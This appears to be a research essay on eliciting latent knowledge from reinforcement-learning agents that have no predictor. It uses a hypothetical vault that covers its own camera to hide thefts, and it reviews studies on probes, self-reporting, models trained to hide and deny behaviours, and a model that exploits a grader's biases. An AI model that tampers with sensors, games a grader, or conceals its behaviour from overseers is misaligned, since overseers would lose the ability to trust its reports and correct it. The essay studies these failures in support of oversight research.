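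One study compared four agents. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a learned model of the game. The other two were a DRC and an ordinary model-free network trained with IMPALA; the latter network shows no sign of planning. For each agent, the researchers trained one reader that saw the current board and action, and another that also saw the agent's plans or internal activity. With 50,000 steps of training data, seeing MuZero's plans raised the reader's accuracy on five actions from 40% to 87%. Seeing the internal activity of the DRC or the IMPALA network improved accuracy moderately.

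The network that read the DRC's activity in these experiments was sizeable and could work out far more on its own than Bush and colleagues' probes could. Chung and colleagues leave open whether the DRC's activity contained a plan or just described the current board in a form that was easier to learn from. The activity of a network with no sign of planning also helped, so an easier description of the board may have been enough.

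For the blue square, the internal activity of the DRC and the IMPALA network gave no improvement. Chung and colleagues think the agents probably ignored the square because it did not affect their reward. Activity from earlier layers of the IMPALA network helped slightly, which suggests that those layers held some information about the square that was lost in later ones. The explicit planners' internal states did help, but the researchers had trained the planners' models to reproduce the whole board, including the blue square.

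Once the panel covers the lens, the real diamond is like the blue square. But the experiment is only weak evidence that agents don't represent such things. Bush and colleagues could read from a DRC which squares it was going to step on, and Chung and colleagues' reader could get the blue square's position from the board. Together, these should provide most of what is needed to answer the question. The results may differ because Chung and colleagues trained their agents for only 25 million steps, or because their question had a deadline of five steps.

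The best predictions for the DRC and the IMPALA network came from a method that didn't use their internals. Chung and colleagues trained a separate model of the game, ran each agent inside it for five steps, and gave the result to the reader. This predicted both actions and visits to the blue square very well. But the separate model forecast what would happen on the board, so the accuracy of that forecast isn't evidence of what the agents themselves represent.

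### Signs of failure in robots

Some robots run on a single large network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Engineers start with a model trained on images and text, then train it on demonstrations of many tasks. The network has no separate predictor, and it learns by copying the demonstrations rather than from reward.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that uses activity in the final layer of these networks to estimate whether the robot is failing. The researchers trained it on successful and failed attempts at some tasks and tested it on others. On new tasks in simulation, it gave a failed attempt a higher failure score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler method, which compared the network's activity with stored examples of success and failure, reached 74%. The activity therefore contains information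 about failure that carries over between tasks, which the researchers call "high-level knowledge about task success and failure".

It is doubtful that this knowledge concerns the future. The 78% figure uses the detector's highest score at any point in an attempt, so the detector could get full credit for noticing a failure after it happened. In one example, the activity moved into the region typical of failures when the robot dropped a pot. In others, the detector flagged a failure after an object slipped from the gripper or after the robot froze. A state that registers an empty gripper would be enough to explain these cases.

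The researchers also had people mark when each attempt went wrong, and found that the detector could potentially raise the alarm earlier. That would be closer to a forecast, but the forecast might come from the detector rather than the robot's network. The detector was trained on labelled failures, so it could have learned that a clumsy approach to an object usually ends badly even if the robot's network had not. The main comparison included no method that used only the camera images, so it does not show how much the network's processing contributed. The main experiments also did not alter the network's activity, so they do not show whether the robot uses this information to choose its movements.

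### When a probe finds nothing

A probe can also fail to find information that is there. Bush and colleagues found the DRC's plan in a map of squares, but they also tested whether the network stored it as a list of upcoming actions in order. The probes for this test took a whole layer of the network as input and had 64 times as many weights as the probes for single squares. For actions up to ten steps ahead, they did only a little better than probes on the raw board. From these results alone, a researcher might have concluded that the network had no plan.

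In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that their network held several plans at once and compared their values. Their probe for a plan's value failed, and they concluded with low confidence that the network didn't choose between plans in this way. The later study found two routes active at once in the same network, and connections that made them compete. The strength of the activity along each route served much of the function of a value, but not in the form that the earlier researchers had looked for.

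A larger, more flexible probe can detect information in more forms, but it can also compute more of the answer itself. A small probe's success, backed by interventions, is therefore the strongest evidence that a network represents something. The strongest evidence that it doesn't is the failure of many kinds of large probe, particularly if they can read comparable facts from the same network. If the owners' probes could read the positions of the stranger, the panel and the mirror, but no probe could read anything about the diamond, the owners would have some reason to think that the network didn't represent the diamond.

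The owners would have to choose the probe's training examples carefully. On ordinary nights the diamond is in the room whenever it is in the picture, so a probe trained to detect the diamond might learn to rely on the picture instead, much as the human simulator does. The owners could stage thefts behind the panel and label those nights correctly. If the probe still found nothing, that would be better evidence that the network has no state for the diamond, although it might have one in a form nobody had thought to look for.

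## Whether a question about consequences has a definite answer

Even if the owners could inspect everything inside the network and had no doubt about how it worked, they would still have to decide whether it knew that the camera was covered, or that the thief was about to leave with the diamond. An appendix to ARC's report on ELK offers informal criteria for deciding what a model knows. They work well for a predictor, but several give odd results for agents without one.

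### ARC's criteria

Christiano and colleagues develop their ideas through a kind of game. One researcher proposes a way of training an honest reporter, and another tries to describe a case in which the trained model would give a bad answer even though it knew a better one. To judge whether the attack succeeds, they need some idea of what the model knew. They list seven features that together would be strong evidence of knowledge. With Z for the fact in question, such as whether the lens is covered, the features are roughly these:

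1. The question is unambiguously about Z, which is something in the real world.
2. The model's answer is very different from the better answer.
3. Z has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
4. The model understands how people use the relevant words, well enough to predict what they would say about Z.
5. Z matters to the training loss, because which output is best depends on Z.
6. Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with Z, and this correlation helps the model to achieve a low loss.
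7. In this particular case, the model's output does much better than it would if the worse answer were true, and it does so because of that same feature.

For an agent trained on reward, a low loss means a high reward. Christiano and colleagues do not think the seven features are necessary for knowledge, and they allow that a model could have all of them and still not really know. They leave the final decision about whether a model knows to human judgment.

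### Four vaults that behave alike

Suppose the panel takes two seconds to swing across the lens. If the motor runs longer, the panel slides past and the camera shows the room again. When a stranger comes in, the network therefore has to send "swing" for two seconds and then "hold" until morning. The network could also drop a steel cage over the pedestal, which stops some thieves but not others.

End-to-end training could produce any of these four vaults, which send exactly the same commands on ordinary nights:

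- A, the forecaster, works out what each command would lead to, both in the picture and in the room behind the panel. It chooses the command with the best picture.
- B, the detector, has an internal feature that switches on when the photograph settles in front of the lens and the footage flickers slightly. The feature makes the network change from "swing" to "hold", and has no other use.
- C, the timer, counts two seconds of "swing" and then sends "hold". Reward shaped this rule, and nothing in the network tracks the lens or the diamond.
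- D, the generalist, takes goals as inputs. Its usual goal is to keep a diamond in the picture, and what it has learned about the building shows only when the owners give it other goals.

One night a thief comes in and the panel covers the lens. The owners ask each vault three questions, and the true answer to all of them is yes:

- Is the camera covered now?
- If the panel stays where it is, will the diamond be gone in an hour?
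- Would the diamond have been safe if the vault had dropped the cage instead?

### Whether the vaults know that the camera is covered

ARC's first three criteria depend on the question and the owners, so the camera question meets them for every vault. It also meets the fifth, because "hold" earns 1 and "swing" earns 0 when the lens is covered, while "swing" is the better command when the panel has not yet reached the lens.

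The sixth criterion depends on what is inside the network. The detector meets it because its feature switches on when the lens is covered, which leads to reward. If the owners forced the feature to stay off, the motor would keep running, the panel would slide past the lens, and the reward would fall from 1 to 0. But the feature only registers a present fact and triggers a command, much as the arms of Watt's governor do. So a feature can be useful in the way ARC describes without carrying any information about what a covered lens will lead to.

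The timer's count nearly meets the same criterion. If the owners kept resetting it, the panel would overshoot and the reward would fall to 0, so the count also helps to earn reward. On ordinary nights it reaches two seconds exactly when the panel covers the lens. The detector's feature differs only in being more robust. On a cold night when the motor runs at half speed, the panel is only halfway across after two seconds. The detector keeps swinging it, while the timer stops and leaves the lens clear. Christiano and colleagues do not specify how wide a range of conditions a correlation must hold across. If training included no cold nights, the count was as reliable as the feature throughout training.

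The seventh criterion applies the same test to a single night. Tonight "hold" earns 1 because the lens is covered, and the detector sends "hold" because of its feature. Neither criterion can be checked from the generalist's behaviour alone, since its choices do not show which internal feature caused them.

All four vaults fail the fourth criterion, which concerns language. A network that has only received footage and sent motor commands has never received the word "covered". The generalist comes closest because it responds correctly to goals, but carrying out a request to uncover the lens is different from predicting what people would say about it.

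A vault that fails this criterion may still know the answer. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality*, which asks when overseers can be at least as well informed as the systems they oversee, points out that asking questions in a fixed language would miss the beliefs of someone who speaks only Spanish. But adding a reporter that answers in English would not by itself solve the problem, because the reporter, like a large probe, may work out the answer itself. It could learn to recognise the flicker in the footage, and would then answer correctly even if the vault's owners attached it to the timer, which does not respond to the flicker.

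Christiano and colleagues describe a similar danger. They write that a reporter can easily "make up" the structure people are looking for when familiar human concepts are a very complicated function of what is inside a model.

### Whether the vaults know about the diamond

For the second question, the forecaster contains exactly the information the owners want, since its forecast shows the thief leaving with the diamond. But when the lens is covered, the reward is 1 whether or not the diamond is taken, so the fifth criterion fails. The sixth and seventh also fail, because the forecaster is not rewarded for being right about the hidden diamond.

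Most people would still say that the forecaster knows the diamond will be gone. ARC can agree, since its criteria are not necessary conditions for knowledge. But then the criteria cannot be used to confirm that an agent knows something that makes no difference to its reward, which is what the owners most need to ask about. The original SmartVault's owners can largely avoid the problem by asking about the tampering instead.

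Whether the cage would have worked does affect which command is best, because the camera would have shown a theft if the lens had been clear. But the panel earns 1 in either case, so again the forecaster gains nothing from being right. To find out whether the cage would have worked, the forecaster would have to return to the moment before it moved the panel and rerun its forecast with the same thief and the cage, because a forecast about thieves in general would give only the odds.

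The table shows what each vault contains that an answer could match or contradict:

| Vault | Is the camera covered now? | Will the diamond be gone in an hour? | Would the cage have kept it safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the forecaster | a state in its forecast | a forecast | a forecast, if it can rerun the night with the same thief |
| B, the detector | a feature with one use | nothing | nothing |
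| C, the timer | a count that usually coincides with the fact | nothing | nothing |
| D, the generalist | choices that depend on the fact | choices that depend on the odds, if it has learned goals about the real diamond | usually nothing definite |

The generalist's entries come from changing its goal. If the owners ask it to show them the room, it moves the panel only when the lens is covered. They could also let it bet, by lighting a lamp, on whether the diamond will be gone in an hour if the panel is left in place. The recovery theorem shows that they could work out the odds it assigns from enough such bets, and an assurance that the diamond will be safe would contradict those bets. But the odds do not generally determine what would have happened on a particular night if the vault had acted differently.

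### An argument that there is nothing to elicit

The timer's row suggests a general argument against extending ELK to agents like it:

1. A report about a consequence can be honest or dishonest only if the agent has a state that represents that consequence.
2. The timer has no state that represents what will happen to the diamond.
3. Therefore nothing the timer reports about the diamond's future can be honest or dishonest, and it has nothing to withhold.

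The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The diamond's future is still definite, because the thief will take the diamond whatever the timer contains. The question of what the timer knows about the diamond also has a definite answer, which is "nothing". Whether the timer's count represents the covered lens is less definite, because the answer depends on how robust a correlation has to be to count as representation.

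The argument also affects what counts as solving ELK. ARC rules out only answers that the model unambiguously "knows" to be worse than others. The timer has no information about the diamond, so ARC's condition allows any answer, including "the diamond is safe". A reporter could therefore meet the condition even if it repeatedly said the diamond was safe when it was gone.

### Whether a belief needs its own state

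The first premise is too strong. The forecaster may not have considered the cage tonight, but it could run the forecast when asked and then answer honestly. People believe many things they have never thought about, such as that no diamond has ever been elected mayor. The premise should require only that the agent has the relevant state or could readily form it from what it already has.

Some philosophers deny that a belief requires any particular internal state. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to have enough of the dispositions that people associate with believing it. These include acting in certain ways, drawing certain conclusions, and feeling surprise if the belief turns out to be false. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) discusses a driver who has learned that a bridge is closed but keeps setting off towards it out of habit. The driver has some of the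 dispositions of a person who believes the bridge is closed and lacks others. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that the driver believes the bridge is closed or that he doesn't, and that no hidden fact would settle the question.

The detector is in a similar position. It holds the panel still when the lens is covered, as an agent that believed the lens was covered might, but it does not use this information to work out anything else. Even if we described everything the detector would do in every situation, we would find no yes-or-no answer to whether it believes the lens is covered. An accurate account would list what depends on the feature and what doesn't.

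Schwitzgebel's view also supports the case for the generalist, because the generalist's choices under different goals are dispositions of the right kind. It does not support the case for the timer, because nothing the timer does or would do varies with what happens to the diamond. The timer has no relevant dispositions, just as it has no relevant internal state, so the argument about it holds for both.

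Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose standards for a more demanding notion of belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they suggest four conditions for treating an internal representation in a language model as belief-like:

- accuracy, which means that it is generally right
- coherence, which means that it fits together with the model's other representations, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should
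- uniformity, which means that the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects
- use, which means that the representation influences what the model does

The detector's feature is accurate and the network uses it. Coherence can barely be tested because the network has so little else for the feature to fit with, and a feature about a single subject cannot show uniformity in a meaningful way. ARC's sixth criterion requires accuracy and use but not coherence or uniformity, which may explain why a simple trigger for a motor can meet it.

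David Chalmers's work on interpretability suggests a way to test the second premise, that the timer has no state about the diamond. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside. He challenges them to build a "thought log" that records all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. A complete log of the timer would establish the second premise because it would have no entry about the diamond, but an incomplete log would leave the same doubt as a probe that finds nothing.

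Anyone compiling a complete log of the detector would have to decide whether to enter its feature as the belief that the lens is covered, as the instruction to stop the motor, or as both. Millikan's account would allow both. More data about the network might not settle the choice.

### Allowing for every reasonable interpretation

Christiano's work on universality does not require choosing one interpretation. *Towards formalizing universality* lists several ways to assign beliefs to a computation. One is to assume that the computation is trying to achieve something and find the beliefs that would make its behaviour sensible. A chess program might then believe that a pawn is worth three moves' advantage. Interpreting the program as trying to play like a human would give it different beliefs. Christiano does not think there is a single right way to assign beliefs, even to people.

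Another method is to ask how the output would have differed if the facts had been different. Suppose a program outputs 1 when given 113,327, and would have output 0 if 113,327 had not been prime. By this method, the program "knows" that the number is prime. Christiano admits that this is imprecise, because 113,327 could not have been anything but prime.

The method works better for facts about the vault, because they could easily have been different. The detector knows that the lens is covered, because it would have sent "swing" if the lens had been clear. The timer doesn't know this, because it would still have sent "hold" if a slow motor had left the lens clear. Neither knows that the thief took the diamond, because neither would have done anything differently if the thief had left it alone.

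Christiano asks overseers to be better informed than the agent on every reasonable interpretation of its beliefs. In the definition, E is the expectation of whoever is judging the overseers, E₁ is the overseers' expectation, and E₂ is the expectation that some interpretation assigns to the agent. The overseers' beliefs "dominate" the agent's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about E₁ and E₂,

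E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁(X) | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

Suppose X is 1 if the lens is covered and 0 otherwise. The judge learns that the overseers put the probability that the lens is covered at 0.9, and that an interpretation of the network gives 0.2. If the overseers dominate the network, the judge's expected value of X is still 0.9, because the overseers have already taken account of anything useful in the network.

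This definition requires a limit on which interpretations are reasonable, though it doesn't require a fact about what the agent really believes. Christiano's informal rule is that the interpretation itself should not do the "hard work". For example, an observer could examine the timer's surroundings, work out that the thief will succeed, and declare that the timer's count means this. The rule excludes crediting the timer with knowing about the theft in this way, because the observer did all the work of predicting it.

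In the comments on the post, one reader objected that an interpreter of an irrational agent ends up prescribing its beliefs rather than finding them. Christiano replied to a related question that he was not assuming any fact of the matter about what an agent believes. He would let someone credit an addition program with views about which operations please God, since adding arbitrary beliefs does not make the program harder for overseers to match. An agent becomes harder to match only through the work that makes its beliefs accurate. This answers the objection for the purpose of oversight, but it does not show whether a particular report was honest.

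### Whether unclear cases can wait

Christiano and colleagues give a practical reply to doubts about what a model knows, which is that every proposal they had considered failed in cases where the model clearly knew better. They expected researchers to have made significant progress by the time the best proposals failed only in debatable cases. They also doubted that anyone would formally define the problem until it was solved.

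This is a sensible way to study predictors, because we don't need a theory of belief to see that a method is inadequate if it can't get the truth out of the forecaster. The reply is less helpful for deciding how far ELK extends. Christiano and colleagues could postpone the unclear cases because they began with a model that had to forecast footage. Someone who begins with a bare policy may encounter the detector or the timer first, and training may never produce a forecaster.

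The borderline cases they discuss also differ from the timer case. In one, an AI knows that viruses cause flu, while the people asking the questions believe that miasma, or bad air, does. In another, people ask whether a chair is still the same chair after someone has replaced it piece by piece. In both cases the AI knows what is going on, but it is unclear how to express this in human terms. The timer's owners ask a clear question about a diamond, but the timer contains nothing that could be translated into an answer.

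Christiano and colleagues come closer to this difficulty in a footnote about the direct translator, where they say they can't precisely specify the functions that convert the predictor's variables into human ones, or even explain why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor and the human both forecast well because each has a model that corresponds to the same reality, so a translator could go from one model to reality and then to the other. That is a good reason to expect a translation for the forecaster, but the timer succeeds because its rule suits the speed of a motor, which gives no reason to expect a translation of anything about the diamond.

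### "I don't know"

The obvious answer for the timer to give about the diamond is "I don't know", which is true if the reporter speaks for the policy. Whether it is also honest depends on how the reporter arrived at it. If the reporter searched the network for information about the diamond and found none, it has a good basis for the answer. A reporter that always says "I don't know" would be right about the timer only by luck, and would conceal what the forecaster knows when asked about the forecaster.

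ARC accepts a superficially similar answer. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain influence which number he picks when a friend asks for a random one. Christiano and colleagues would not mind if the AI attributed his choice to chance, because people have no better explanation of such choices. They would mind if machines had replaced the part of his brain that recalls the capital of France and the AI said he had learned the answer at school. In these examples "chance", or "something beyond your ken", stands for events that the human cannot follow. The owners can learn from such an answer that the usual explanation is false, which may be all they need, whereas they learn nothing about the room from the timer's "I don't know".

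It would also be hard to train a reporter to say "I don't know" at the right times. To handle human errors in the training data, Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing each answer with an alternative and giving it a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse, and 0 otherwise. On an easy night, when everyone can see the diamond on its pedestal, "it is there" is clearly better than "I don't know". A reporter attached to the timer would therefore get a loss of 1 for answering "I don't know", even though the timer has no information about the diamond. It would get a lower loss by learning to find the diamond in the footage itself.

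On a night when the owners can't tell what has happened, neither "it is there" nor "I don't know" would receive a loss. The reporter might then keep answering from the footage and say that the diamond is there. ARC's human simulator behaves the same way, but here there is no underlying knowledge for a better reporter to reveal.

Evaluators could instead reward "I don't know" whenever the underlying policy lacks the information. But then they would have to know whether the policy is a timer or a forecaster, and the two send identical commands on ordinary nights. Feedback on behaviour alone is not enough, as in Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem, so evaluators would need evidence from inside the network.

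### Reasons that nobody has thought of

Nothing in the timer knows about the lens, even though the timer's behaviour is well suited to covering it. Animals can also behave in ways that serve a purpose they don't understand. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, and this benefits the chick because its foster parents will then bring it all their food. The chick doesn't need to understand this reason, and natural selection has no mind to understand it. Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale, which explains why the behaviour exists even if nobody has ever thought of it.

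The rationale for swinging the panel is that the owners judge the vault by its footage, and the photograph makes the footage look right. That is why the response earned reward and training kept it. An engineer who worked this out would learn something true about the vault, but the vault itself may not have represented it.

The knowledge might instead be in the training process, whose outcome depended on whether covering the lens worked. If the panel had carried no photograph, the swings would have received a reward of 0 and training would not have strengthened them. By Christiano's method of asking what would have happened if the facts had been different, the training process as a whole counts as knowing that swinging the panel keeps the picture looking right. This knowledge is very limited, because REINFORCE keeps no record of why the reward was 1.

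Even this limited knowledge does not extend to the diamond. Suppose the panel covered the lens on 1,000 training nights, and the owners put the diamond back on its pedestal before each one, with no record of this reaching the training process. Thieves might have taken it on 300 of those nights or on none. Either way, the footage would have been the same and every reward would have been 1, so training would have produced the same weights. The theft is a side effect that played no part in selecting the response, so no rationale for the response includes it.

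This creates a gap in what Christiano calls informed oversight, in which an overseer understands enough of what an agent knows to detect any trouble it deliberately causes. The timer covers the camera without deliberating, so an overseer could have all the information the timer has and still not find out that the camera was covered.

*Towards formalizing universality* considers a version of this problem in which a process that selects from a very large number of computations may find one that fools the overseers, even if no single computation would have been expected to. Christiano responds by requiring the overseers to be better informed than the entire process, including the selection. In practice, the overseers might examine individual training examples, or work with assistants that share the network's weights and activity throughout its training.

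For the vault, this could mean going back to the first nights on which swinging the panel earned reward. If the owners had kept the footage and the commands, they might notice the flicker, ask what the panel was doing then, and discover the photograph. The evidence would have been in the records before anyone drew that conclusion. The owners could not learn about the thefts from these records, because the camera never recorded what happened behind the panel.

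Christiano and colleagues list several ways footage might look normal when the world is not, including a working camera that points at a moving picture of a person. They observe that it can look normal "only because someone somewhere did additional work". In the timer's case, nobody had to do that work on purpose. Training tried many commands, the owners rewarded the ones that looked good, and the panel ended up across the lens. The camera can stay covered every night without anyone knowing, including the network that covers it, unless the thief happens to look up.

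## Training such an agent to report on itself

A network that covers its camera without knowing it could still learn to report that the camera is covered. Its owners could attach a reporter, train it on nights when they know what happened, and get correct answers on new nights. They would then want to know whether this training had revealed knowledge the network already had or created new knowledge. Only knowledge the network already had could help explain its earlier behavior, though new knowledge could be just as true and useful.

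### How children learn to state what they can do

Children often master a skill before they can explain it. Karmiloff-Smith (1986), in *From meta-processes to conscious access*, described this development in three phases. First, the child gets a procedure to work, such as using the right article with each noun when learning to talk. Next, the child unconsciously compares such procedures with one another. Performance can get worse in this phase, because the child may do more than the task needs and make new mistakes. The child can put the knowledge into words only in the last phase.

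On this account, the child's information comes from the working procedure but is now in a new form that other parts of the mind can use. Carassa and Tirassa objected that the account is about how people use knowledge, not how they represent it. If they are right, a child who learns to explain a skill may only have found a new use for an old representation. *Précis of Beyond modularity* (2010), a summary of Karmiloff-Smith's later book, adds that development rarely changes all of a child's abilities at once, so a child who can explain one skill may not be able to explain another.

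REINFORCE includes nothing like the later phases. It rewards the vault for swinging the panel well, but not for turning that skill into something the network could state. If the owners want statements, they have to add training for that, and the added training might teach the network the information it reports as well as how to report it.

### Telling revealed knowledge from created knowledge

If a small reporter needs only a few training examples to answer well, the network probably already contained the answer in an accessible form. But the reporter can also learn a fact quickly if it is obvious in the footage, so the owners should attach the same reporter to an untrained policy for comparison, as researchers do with probes. If the reporter does equally well there, the trained policy contributed nothing to its answers.

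The reporter's mistakes are better evidence that it is reading the policy. Suppose the owners attach a reporter to the timer, which stops the panel too early on cold nights and leaves the lens clear. On such a night, a reporter that reads the timer's count will wrongly answer that the lens is covered, while one that has learned to examine the footage will correctly answer that it isn't. The false answer suggests that the reporter is reading the policy because the answer is wrong when the action is wrong.

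The network and the reporter could still make the same mistakes for a reason outside the policy, such as footage too dark for either to use. Correct answers on easy nights are weak evidence of honesty, since Christiano and colleagues' human simulator would give them too. Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest agent, so the owners need comparisons like these even if the reporter's record is perfect.

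### Attaching a reporter to a policy

*Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale and colleagues, 2020) reports the comparison most relevant to agents without a predictor. The agents explored a simulated L-shaped room containing objects of up to 50 shapes and 10 colours, and earned a reward of 1 the first time they reached each object. The reporter was a second network that started from the agent's internal state, read a question such as "What shape is the red object?", and gave a one-word answer. Training the reporter did not change the agent.

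| Agent behind the reporter | All questions | Shape questions | Colour questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| an agent that saw nothing | 29% | 4% | 10% |
| trained only on reward | 31% | 4% | 10% |
| also trained to forecast what it would see | 60% | 72% | 81% |
| also trained to answer the questions | 63% | 96% | 81% |

The agent that was trained only on reward explored well, typically visiting every object more than once, so it had seen everything needed to answer the questions. But the reporter did no better on shapes and colours with this agent than with one that had seen nothing. Making the reporter larger didn't help either, although it did help with the forecasting agent. The most likely explanation is that the agent had no reason to remember shapes and colours, because every object earned the same reward.

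In the last row, Das and colleagues let the reporter's training change the agent as well, and accuracy on shapes rose from 4% to 96%. This is a very clear case of training creating knowledge, because the room and the reward for exploring stayed the same, and the agent learned to remember shapes when the questions required it. If the owners trained the timer this way, it might start to register whether the lens is covered. Its later answers could be accurate, but they would describe the retrained network rather than the original timer.

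Das and colleagues asked only about an agent's surroundings, so their experiment doesn't show that agents trained on reward know nothing about the consequences of their actions. The Sokoban network had a readable plan for its boxes, and the boxes did affect its reward. Together, the results suggest that a reporter attached to an unchanged policy can recover the information the policy needed for its reward, but may recover little else.

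### Adding a forecast during training

The forecasting agent in the table conveyed much more, even though nobody had trained it to answer questions. It was trained on an extra task, called SimCore, in which it predicted the images it would see several steps ahead given its own actions. Shapes and colours affect those images, so keeping track of them helped the agent make its predictions. It also collected more reward than the agent without a forecast.

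The reporter's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of forecast the agent learns to make. Das and colleagues also trained an agent to pick out the real future frame from frames taken at other times. That agent explored well too, but the reporter reached only 32% accuracy overall. The agent may have been able to tell frames apart without tracking the details that the questions were about.

The knowledge conveyed this way belongs to the agent, but the extra task has changed that agent. A vault that learned to forecast its footage would need to track the panel but would not need to track the diamond behind it, like the original SmartVault's predictor. Its owners would also no longer be studying an agent without a predictor.

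Recording an agent's expected outcomes need not change the agent. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proposes keeping such a record alongside the agent's q-values. It first proves that the expected outcomes generally can't be recovered from the q-values afterwards. If the panel and the mirror both earn the vault a reward of 1, the value 1 does not determine which picture the vault expects to show. The proof covers only what can be read from the values, so a network's internal activity might still contain more information.

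Their record, which they call a belief map, lists how often the agent expects to visit each later combination of state and action. Write H(s, a) for the list that belongs to taking action a in state s. Whenever training updates a q-value, the same kind of rule updates the list:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · q(s′, a′) − q(s, a))

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α · (1ₛ,ₐ + γ · H(s′, a′) − H(s, a))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action with the highest value there, and γ makes later events count for less. The term 1ₛ,ₐ adds one visit to the current state and action. If the values and the lists both start at zero, the q-value always equals the sum of the expected visits, each multiplied by its reward. This guarantee does not hold for deep networks, which start from random weights, although the method worked well in the experiments.

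Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack player on a small, fixed set of past experience. It played too cautiously and stopped drawing cards early because, as its belief map showed, it gave too much weight to going over 21 after drawing a card. Simulating future hands would show what would actually happen to the player, rather than what it expected to happen.

But the map is probably not the player's own belief, because the player never consults it and would play the same way if someone deleted it. Ordinary training would have thrown away information about the experience that produced the values, and the map preserves it. A similar record for the vault would list the pictures that followed each command, but not thefts that the camera didn't capture.

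### Running the policy inside a separate predictor

The owners could also leave the policy unchanged and run it in a separate simulation of the building, which would show what the agent will do and what will change as a result. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that model-free agents can intend outcomes, but accepts that such an agent cannot provide this information by itself.

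Chung and colleagues, who used this method to predict visits to the blue square, also tested it with deliberately poor models of Sokoban. In the simulation produced by a model that was too small, a box went through a wall and the blue square disappeared. Predictions of the agents' next moves became less accurate with the poor models. The researchers suggest this is partly because a bad simulation puts an agent in situations it never met in training, where it may not act as it would in the real game.

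These are mistakes in the predictor's knowledge. The method uses the policy only for its choices, so it would work as well for the timer as for a vault that forecasts everything. The owners can therefore use it to answer "what will happen if we leave this network in charge?", but this doesn't show that the network knows the answer. If the predictor forecasts only footage, the owners will still have to find out what it knows about the diamond, which is the original ELK problem.

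### Language models that describe their own habits

Agents built on language models can answer questions without any extra reporter. They began as text predictors, so they aren't pure cases of agents without a predictor, but they are still useful for studying whether a system can state a tendency it learned only from examples.

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on examples of a behaviour, such as taking risks, without training them to describe it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one such model, when asked about its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries, answered "Risk-seeking". The paper also describes a follow-up in which Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly generated weights for the attributes of each option. The model could report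 the weights accurately without seeing its own choices, and further training improved its reports.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a rank-1 adapter, about the smallest standard add-on for fine-tuning, was enough to produce this effect, and that adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's activity recovered the full behavioural effect. This suggests that a single internal change can affect both what the model chooses and how it describes itself, which is the kind of common cause that Evans looked for in tacit knowledge. The paper also found that these internal representations were specific to one domain.

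A model's self-descriptions can also change when further training changes its behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on data that made them broadly harmful, then on data that reversed this. The harmful models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned models rated themselves.

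All of these reports describe tendencies. A model can correctly call itself risk-seeking without predicting what a particular gamble will lead to. In the vault, the equivalent report would be "I tend to swing the panel when a stranger comes in", which the owners could learn from the log of the agent's commands.

### Training models to report hidden behaviour

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make such reports more dependable. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, such as adding mistakes when a user asks it to fix spelling. They then trained one small add-on, the introspection adapter, to make every copy describe its own behaviour. With M for the original model, Δᵢ for the change that gave copy i its behaviour, and A for the adapter, training raises the probability of the correct description y in answer to a question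 x:

p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)

The original model and the adapter are the same for every copy, so if two copies correctly give different answers to the same question, the difference must come from Δᵢ. This is good evidence that the adapter draws on something in each copy, particularly when it works on copies it never trained with.

Shenoy and colleagues tested this on AuditBench, an existing set of 56 models trained to hide a behaviour and deny it. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. In a smaller model, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer did 68.9% as well as the full adapter. The researchers conclude that the adapter draws out an ability the model already has rather than teaching it a new one.

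That conclusion is plausible for these models, but it may depend on how the researchers made them. For most of the training copies, they generated examples by giving the original model a written instruction to behave in a certain way, so the behaviour began as something the model could represent in words. The timer's habit did not begin that way, so there might be nothing for a small adapter to turn into words.

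When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to models without the behaviours it had been trained on, the models often reported those behaviours anyway. They also tested a model that had learned to exploit an automated grader's biases. The model reported 16 of its 52 habits with the adapter, compared with 2 without it, but never said that it was trying to score well with the grader. Similarly, a vault might report that it covers the lens but not why.

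*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same set-up and defines the target of a report as the change fine-tuning made to the weights. A vault trained from scratch has no earlier version that already understood language, so its owners would have no equivalent change to ask about.

### Reading a language model's activity

Other researchers train one model to explain another's activity. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to answer questions about a list of internal activity included in their input. They used about a million training examples, which included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involved working out which words came before or after the activity.

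One of their tests resembles the comparison the vault's owners need. They taught some models facts about 100 fictional people, such as each person's favourite food, then gave them only "My name is" followed by one of the names. An oracle that had never trained on these facts had to read them from the models' activity. For the openly available models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained oracle to about 14% with a trained one. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, but the amount of oracle training made no clear difference.

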